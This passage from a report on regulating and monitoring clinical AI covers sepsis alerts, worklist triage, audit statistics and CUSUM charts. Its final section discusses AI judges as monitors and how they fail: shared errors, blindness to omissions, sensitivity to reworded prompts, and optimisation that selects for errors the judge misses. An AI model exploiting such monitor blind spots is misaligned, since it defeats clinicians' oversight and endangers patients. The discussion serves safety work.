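The examples suggest that the European question is whether the output is directed at a particular patient, which is close to the first of the five conditions. The question can't simply be whether anyone benefits, because fewer infections benefit individual patients too.

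Under the guidance, the risk of harm also has no bearing on whether software is a medical device. An outbreak detector could therefore fall outside device law even if its failure exposed a whole hospital to an infection. Neither the US exclusion nor the European question covers whether staff can respond in time, so hospitals have to check this themselves.

Software that monitors another AI system may be regulated even if it never produces an output about an individual patient. The European guidance covers modules intended to monitor the medical performance of devices such as pacemakers, so it might also cover a program that checks a diagnostic AI for drift.

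### A sepsis alert is about one patient

Bayesian Health (2026) says its platform "continuously monitors every patient" and identifies those who need attention. Each alert concerns one person, so this is not aggregate monitoring. One way to distinguish individual from aggregate tasks is to imagine a ward with a single patient. A sepsis alert would be just as useful there, but a program that compares infection rates between wards would have almost nothing to compare.

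Sepsis alerts also fail the third and fourth conditions. Accurate alerts about other patients don't help someone whose sepsis the program missed, and sepsis can kill within hours.

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) showed that it performed poorly. In 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

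The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's program on April 30, 2026, and the company says it is the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive clearance. The program analyzes 115 kinds of information from a patient's record and displays a flag when the risk of sepsis is high. According to the summary published by the FDA, a study of 7,732 hospital visits gave these results:

| Visits | Flagged | Not flagged |
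|---|---|---|
| With sepsis (233) | 185 within 24 hours of onset | 48, or flagged outside that period |
| Without sepsis (7,499) | 784 | 6,715 |

The program's sensitivity was 79.4%, with a plausible range of 74.2% to 84.6%. This missed the company's target, which was a range entirely above 80%. The FDA cleared the program based on all the evidence, including how individual flags performed. A patient can trigger several flags during one visit. Only 221 of the 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct, so staff would see between seven and eight false alarms for every correct flag.

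These results look better than those of Epic's model, but the studies counted cases differently, so only a direct comparison could show by how much. A flag also counted as correct if it appeared up to 24 hours after sepsis began. The 79.4% therefore doesn't measure how often the program gave doctors useful advance warning.

Some evidence suggests that the alerts help. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cites a 2022 study of more than 764,000 visits to five hospitals, in which patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to act on alerts or ignore them, so the patients whose alerts they ignored may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that an alert's value depends on someone responding to it.

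*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) confirms that the FDA treats sepsis alerts as devices, partly because the decision is time-critical. Bayesian Health's program is also advisory, since its instructions say that clinicians should not use a flag as the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. The company plans to track the program's accuracy after release, which is an aggregate task that people can oversee through on-the-loop monitoring, but they can't oversee the sepsis alerts themselves this way.

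### Lists of patients to recall

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes who are overdue for a blood test, and enough staff to call 200 of them. A program ranks all 1,000 by their risk of complications. Although the program seems to meet the second condition because staff decide whom to call, a patient ranked 640th is left out because of the ranking, without anyone deciding it. Probably no one will look at that patient's record.

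The list is therefore a set of individual outputs, and the dangerous errors are near the bottom. A clinic can reduce the harm from these errors by using the ranking only to add help. If all 1,000 patients still receive the usual letter and the top 200 also get a call, a patient the program ranks too low is no worse off than before. The clinic could also call a few randomly chosen patients from the other 800 to check whether the program ranked any of them too low.

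The list's legal status depends on what it does. The FDA does not treat reminders to clinicians about cancer screening, vaccinations or routine diabetes tests as device functions if the software meets the other criteria for decision support. A developer might instead argue that a ranked list is population health management, but that argument would be weaker if the program predicted which patients were about to become seriously ill.

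### Reordering a radiologist's worklist

Some software analyzes scans as they arrive and moves those with a suspected emergency, such as a brain bleed, to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every scan, but the software changes the order before anyone approves it.

Suppose 40 scans are waiting in random order and each takes three minutes to read. On average, a patient waits 58.5 minutes before the radiologist starts on their scan. If the program moves eight scans to the front, those patients wait an average of 10.5 minutes and everyone else waits an average of 70.5. The radiologist therefore reaches a patient whose bleed the program detects 48 minutes sooner on average, but reaches one whose bleed it misses 12 minutes later.

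That may be a good trade, but it is between individual patients, so the task isn't aggregate. The delay could also be much longer than 12 minutes in a busy department, where newly flagged scans keep pushing the others back. A limit on how long any scan can wait would protect these patients, and staff can easily return to the original order if the program fails. With those safeguards, reordering could reasonably run without anyone approving each change, but because the delay is small and limited, not because of the number of scans in the queue.

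The law also treats this as more than administration. In the US, software that analyzes a scan is generally a medical device, whatever it does with the result. The European guidance gives a very similar example, software that automatically reorders laboratory tests, though it doesn't mention radiology queues in this context.

### Monitoring patients at home

Home monitoring can be aggregate or individual, depending on what the software does with the readings. A program might report that 8% of a clinic's heart failure patients have stopped sending data this week, which would help staff find a faulty sensor or a confusing app. If it alerts a nurse that one patient's oxygen is falling, it's making an individual judgment.

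Delay is a particular problem because no nurse is in the room. If staff look at the dashboard only at 9 a.m., an alert at 10 p.m. waits 11 hours. Patients therefore need to know when nobody is watching and what to do during those hours. The program should also distinguish a patient whose readings are normal from one whose readings have stopped arriving, since neither would trigger an alert based on high or low values.

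Under European guidance, a system that only transfers and displays readings is not a device, but adding alerts may make it one. The FDA regards software as a device if it checks a glucose monitor's readings every 30 minutes and notifies a professional about possible low blood sugar. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims (2026) notes that companies with nearly identical products may disagree about whether they are devices, even when the products neither analyze data nor generate alerts. In July 2026, the FDA asked the public for evidence on how excluded software affects patient safety, including through alert fatigue.

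### When errors affect a whole group

The main objection to on-the-loop monitoring of aggregate systems is that their errors can do more damage than a mistake about one patient. If an infection tracker wrongly shows a rise on one ward, the infection team might spend two weeks there while a real outbreak grows on another.

The fourth condition answers this objection if the team can discover that it is on the wrong ward and move before many more patients are infected. Fresh data from the same program might repeat the error, so the team also needs other evidence that could reveal it, such as nurses' reports or a quick check of laboratory results.

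None of the five conditions prevents a program from working poorly for a subgroup. Suppose an infection tracker detects 90% of infections in most patients but only 50% in the 5% of patients who speak little English, because their symptoms are poorly recorded. Its overall sensitivity is still 88%. More data won't correct the problem, because the new records have the same gaps, and the people who can stop the program won't do so if they don't know about the problem.

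US health systems used software to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the software predicted patients' future costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking the predictions against later costs would not have revealed the bias, because those costs reflected the same unequal spending.

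Hospitals therefore also need to check results separately for groups that the program might serve badly, using information that can reveal what the program misses. For the infection tracker, staff could read a sample of charts and interview some patients through an interpreter.

Differences in accuracy between patient groups are hard to detect when a group is small. Bayesian Health's study found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or ethnicity, but it included only 233 visits with sepsis. If 23 of those patients belonged to one group, and the program really detected 60% of cases in that group and 80% in everyone else, a study of this size would have about a 40% chance of missing the difference. A hospital might need to combine several years of data, or review extra patients from the smaller group, to detect it.

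## What makes on-the-loop monitoring effective?

On-the-loop monitoring is effective when a hospital notices that a system has become less accurate and can stop it before many more patients are harmed. A system's performance can drift after release because the patients, the data, medical practice or the model itself change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* documents this in an algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration used nationwide. It also cites a widely used sepsis model that raised more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the extra alerts probably disrupted care.

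Supervisors can rarely see drift in a single case, because even a good system makes some mistakes. They have to count the mistakes and know how many to expect.

### Six steps

Consider software like ChestLink, which reports some chest X-rays as normal by itself. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss how UK hospitals could monitor such software, although UK radiation rules currently require a human to sign every report. A hospital that wanted to use it safely would need to do six things:

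1. **Choose the harm to track.** Here it is a miss, meaning an X-ray that the software reports as normal although it shows something a doctor should act on. The definition matters a great deal. In the NHS evaluation described earlier, the miss rate would be zero if only clinically significant errors counted.
2. **Obtain the true answer.** Radiologists re-read some of the cleared X-rays. The hospital should mix these into their ordinary work, so that they don't know which ones the software has already called normal. A second radiologist should settle doubtful cases.
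3. **Draw a random sample.** Hospitals normally find errors by comparing radiologists' reports, which is impossible if no radiologist wrote one. Nash and colleagues also warn against relying on incident reports, because staff report few of the problems they have with devices.
4. **Set the alarm limit in advance.** Otherwise, it is easy to explain away a bad month.
5. **Name who may stop the software.** Someone must have this power at night and on weekends too.
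6. **Keep a fallback ready.** If the software stops, radiologists have to read everything it would have cleared.

Experts don't always agree on the true answer in the second step. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three urologists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. If radiologists disagreed that much about X-rays, the measured miss rate would depend on which radiologists were on duty.

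### Inputs, outputs, outcomes and overrides

A hospital can monitor what goes into the software, what comes out, what happens to patients, and how often clinicians overrule it:

| What the hospital monitors | Example for the X-ray software | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages and the type of scanner | Errors on X-rays that look much like the old ones |
| Outputs | The share of X-rays that the software clears | Errors that cancel out, such as more missed cancers and more false alarms |
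| Outcomes | Cancers that doctors diagnose after a normal report | Recent errors, because the diagnosis comes later |
| Overrides | How often a doctor questions a normal report | Errors that no doctor notices |

A system's inputs and outputs can be monitored immediately. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes two screening services where a newly introduced AI system recommended further tests for 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AI's rates were above target, so after about two weeks the researchers adjusted its threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They didn't have to wait for cancers to appear, but the rates couldn't show whether the system was still finding the right women. The mix of women also varied so much from week to week that gradual drift would have been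 hard to see.

Hospitals can also rerun the software regularly on the same test cases. Innolitics suggests doing this every night to catch a supplier that changes the underlying model without telling anyone. These tests can't reveal a change in the hospital's patients, because the cases stay the same.

Overrides are the hardest of the four to interpret because a falling override rate is as ambiguous as a high agreement rate. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* tracked how much staff corrected AI-drawn outlines on radiotherapy planning scans. Staff made smaller corrections in routine use than when they first tested the software, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They might have come to trust the software too much, but the researchers thought it more likely that staff had taken extra care during the initial test.

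### Is it drift or chance?

A control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that mark its normal range. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) explains that hospitals already use such charts to monitor the quality of care. The charts are meant to separate ordinary variation from an unexpected change, such as a new scanner or a new disease. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for the cause.

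The simplest charts often set their limits three standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, 99.73% of them will fall inside the limits, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Most points are therefore uninformative on their own, and measurements can stay inside the limits for months after a small change.

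Tighter limits detect more changes but raise more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this trade-off by introducing an artificial shift into 48 simulated runs of models that predict disease risk. The tightest limit detected the shift in 41 runs and raised at least one false alarm in 11. A limit twice as wide detected it in 38 runs and raised false alarms in only 3, but typically took two monitoring periods longer to detect the shift. A hospital with few people to investigate alarms might reasonably prefer the wider limit.

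### Auditing 500 X-rays a month

Suppose the software clears 10,000 X-rays a month and radiologists re-read a random 500 of them, or 5%, which is the low end of the range in the final phase of Utah's prescription pilot. The hospital accepts a miss rate of 0.2% and considers 1% dangerous. The radiologists will find an average of one miss a month at the acceptable rate and five at the dangerous rate, but the number will vary by chance.

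If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding exactly *k* misses in the sample is:

C(500, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(500, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* X-rays from 500. Adding up the chances for 0, 1, 2 and 3 misses, and subtracting the total from 1, gives the chance of four or more. The same method works for other alarm limits:

| Misses that trigger an alarm | Months with a false alarm, at a 0.2% miss rate | Months with an alarm, at a 1% miss rate |
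|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 56% |

A limit of four seems a sensible compromise. It would cause a false alarm about once every four and a half years, and a rise to 1% would go undetected for two months in a row only about 7% of the time.

Even so, the software would miss about 100 patients each month at the higher rate. The audit would find about 5 of them, and the other 95 would go home with a normal report. Auditing limits how long the harm continues but can't prevent the first cases. After an alarm, the hospital could find many of the other patients by re-reading every X-ray the software had recently cleared. At three minutes per X-ray, re-reading a month of them would take 500 hours.

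The hospital can improve these odds by paying radiologists to audit more X-rays. If they audited 1,000 a month and six misses triggered an alarm, false alarms would still occur in about 2% of months, but the hospital would detect a rise in the miss rate to 1% in 93% of months. The larger audit would take 50 hours a month instead of 25. Spreading the audit over the month adds no reading time and lets staff act as soon as misses reach the alarm threshold.

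If reviewers find no misses in a month's sample of 500 X-rays, the true miss rate could still be about 0.6%, by the rule of three.

### Cumulative sum charts

The monthly limit often fails to detect smaller increases in the miss rate. If the rate rose from 0.2% to 0.5%, the software would miss 30 more patients a month, but the audit would trigger an alarm in only 24% of months. If the audit found three misses every month, three times the expected number, it would never trigger an alarm.

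A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by carrying evidence forward from one month to the next. For example, the hospital could start at zero, then each month add the number of misses it found and subtract 1.5, resetting the total to zero if it falls below. At the acceptable rate, an average month adds 1 and subtracts 1.5, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the alarm limit is 3, two months in a row with three misses each will trigger an alarm, because the total rises to 1.5 and then to 3.

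This chart would raise false alarms about as rarely as the monthly limit of four. On average, it would detect a rise to 0.5% after 3.6 months, compared with 4.1 for the monthly limit, but it would take slightly longer to detect a sudden rise to 1%, at 1.5 months instead of 1.4. The advantage is modest because the audit's small sample yields few misses, which would limit any chart.

The amount to subtract depends on the change the hospital wants to detect. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the usual formula. If the acceptable rate is θ₀ and the rate to detect is θ₁, each bad outcome adds log(θ₁/θ₀) to the total, and each good outcome adds log((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is slightly negative. For rates of 0.2% and 0.5%, a miss adds 0.92 and a correctly cleared X-ray subtracts 0.003. About 300 correct results therefore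 offset one miss, and 500 offset about 1.6 misses, close to the 1.5 in the example.

Hospitals can apply the same method to outputs. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used cumulative sums to check whether chest X-ray programs were reporting more or fewer abnormalities than expected. It adjusted for age and sex, since older patients tend to have more abnormalities. The monitoring platform kept its raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers collected one site's data too late to reanalyze them. A hospital that deletes its data this quickly might be unable to find the cause of an alarm.

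### When outcomes arrive late or change

Some outcomes are known too late to be useful as a warning. For a program that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days, Feng and colleagues suggest also checking how well it predicts survival at five days. The earlier outcome needn't be a perfect substitute, because the main harm from a false alarm is an unnecessary investigation.

A harder problem is that good advice can change the outcome it predicted. Suppose a program warns staff when a patient's blood pressure is about to drop dangerously. Of 100 patients heading for such a drop, it flags 80, and treatment prevents the drop in 40 of them. The records then show 60 drops, of which the program predicted 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%. The warnings for the 40 patients it helped look like false alarms. If staff get better at responding and prevent 60 drops, the program's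 apparent sensitivity falls to 50%, although its predictions are as good as before. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch off a program that was helping patients.

The cleanest solution is to hide the program's predictions for a few randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes. But that could mean withholding a useful warning about a patient in danger, and Feng and colleagues say the ethics need examination. Statistical adjustments avoid this problem but depend on strong assumptions. Image-reading software is easier to monitor in this respect, because a radiologist can recheck the same X-ray whatever happened to the patient.

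### The people who do the watching

People find it hard to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for occasional irregular movements began to miss more of them within half an hour. Supervising reliable software is a similar task. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which summarizes earlier reviews, lists reduced scrutiny and errors of omission among the effects of using clinical AI.

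Auditors can also lose focus, since at the acceptable miss rate they would read 500 X-rays to find one error. If tired radiologists noticed only 70% of the misses in their sample, the chance of catching a rise in the miss rate to 1% in a given month would fall from 74% to 46%. Short sessions might help. The hospital could also slip some X-rays with known abnormalities into the audit and count how many the radiologists find, which would at least show how far to trust the audit's result.

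A more basic problem at many hospitals is that monitoring isn't anyone's job. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts and found no well-resourced, structured plans for maintaining AI, even at large academic centers. One health system started with yearly checks of its models because it had previously done none. One interviewee recalled a laboratory computer system that produced wrong results for six months. The problem was discovered only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

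Surveys give a somewhat better impression. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it, but most of these had no way to detect drift continuously. The figure appears to be the share of hospitals using predictive AI that monitored all or most of their models. About another fifth monitored a few. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92% of organizations in a 2026 survey of 25 health system executives evaluated outside AI tools before using them. Their methods ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots, but testing before use can't detect later drift.

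Monitoring also costs money every month, unlike a test before purchase. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* warns that hospitals can overlook this cost by treating monitoring as ordinary IT work, without asking what their staff will have to stop doing. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to address the lack of infrastructure and resources for monitoring. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched an AI certification in June 2026 that covers monitoring, but HIT Consultant notes that it is voluntary. If the FDA accepts less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterward, it will need to know that someone is available to do the monitoring.

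Manufacturers could do more of the monitoring, and they can combine data from many hospitals. But Feng and colleagues point out that a company has a conflict of interest when it monitors its own product. They want an independent body to do it and regulators to be able to suspend an algorithm that drifts at several sites. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter.

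Even with enough staff, how much monitoring helps is uncertain. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* concludes that there is still little direct evidence on monitoring AI in live clinical use. The arithmetic above shows what an audit could detect, but not how quickly a real hospital would respond.

### Stopping the software

An alarm protects patients only if someone has the knowledge, time, authority and practical ability to act on it. Deciding the response in advance helps. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists responses ranging from reviewing or recalibrating a system to restricting or withdrawing it, depending on the risk. If all the misses came from one new scanner, for example, the hospital could send that scanner's X-rays to radiologists and keep using the software for the rest.

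When the cause is unknown, a pause is usually the safer choice. Pausing the X-ray software for a week would give radiologists about 2,500 more X-rays to read, or 125 hours of work. That time is wasted if the alarm was false, but if the miss rate really is 1%, another week of automatic reporting would miss about 25 patients. Since false alarms should come only once every few years, the hospital could let any alarm pause the software automatically and require a named doctor to approve restarting it.

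That plan depends on having enough radiologists to read the X-rays. A one-month pause would require 500 hours of reading, roughly the work of four people who each read for 30 hours a week. A hospital that cut those posts after buying the software could not stop using it without creating a backlog that would include patients with cancer. The hospital might arrange for another hospital or an outside company to read the X-rays, and should test the arrangement by switching the software off for a day.

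Auditing can help radiologists keep the skills they need to read X-rays without the software. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will become worse at recognizing normal ones. They suggest giving radiologists a random selection of normal X-rays and having trainees re-read some that the software has cleared.

### Could a second AI do the watching?

In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, according to Innolitics. It also asks how to evaluate such an agent, as Abou Mrad and colleagues point out.

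The case for using AI for monitoring is strongest where there is too much for people to check. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite one company whose software drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week. A second AI could check every note before it entered the patient's record, whereas an audit finds most errors after that, if at all.

Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) describes a system that monitors software for detecting brain bleeds. Five independent models analyze the same scan as the software, and the system measures how closely their results agree with the software's. When they disagree, the system warns the radiologist that the result is less reliable. The method doesn't require access to the software's internal workings, which companies usually keep secret.

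But agreement between AI systems is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. In one evaluation of advice about children's care, AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. When asked only to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Panels of several models agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single model.

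AI judges also have trouble noticing omissions. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that eight designs of AI judge could detect added or altered facts in a clinical note, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. A judge might therefore approve a note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Small changes to a judge's instructions can also change its results. In an audit of three commercial note-writing programs, the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors before its instructions were reworded and 79.0% afterward.

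A judge becomes less useful as a monitor if developers also use it to improve the system. If they keep whichever version the judge scores highest, they may select for errors that the judge misses. The scores could then rise while patients' care gets worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to test these changes independently and to review random cases that the judge didn't flag. They also suggest a cumulative sum chart of how often clinicians disagree with the judge. A rise in disagreement would prompt a check of both the judge and the system it monitors, since either could have drifted.

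The X-ray example shows why the random cases matter. Suppose the software misses 100 patients in a month, and a second AI checks all 10,000 cleared X-rays. It catches 80% of the misses and wrongly flags 5% of the normal X-rays. Radiologists would read 575 flagged X-rays, only slightly more than in the original audit, and find 80 of the 100 patients instead of about 5. Now suppose that neither system can detect half of the misses, and the second AI still catches 80% of the rest. It would flag 535 X-rays and find only 40 of the patients. A hospital that counted only the flags would see little change. Radiologists could discover the problem by re-reading a large enough random sample of the X-rays that neither system flagged, because the miss rate among them would be about 0.6% instead of 0.2%.
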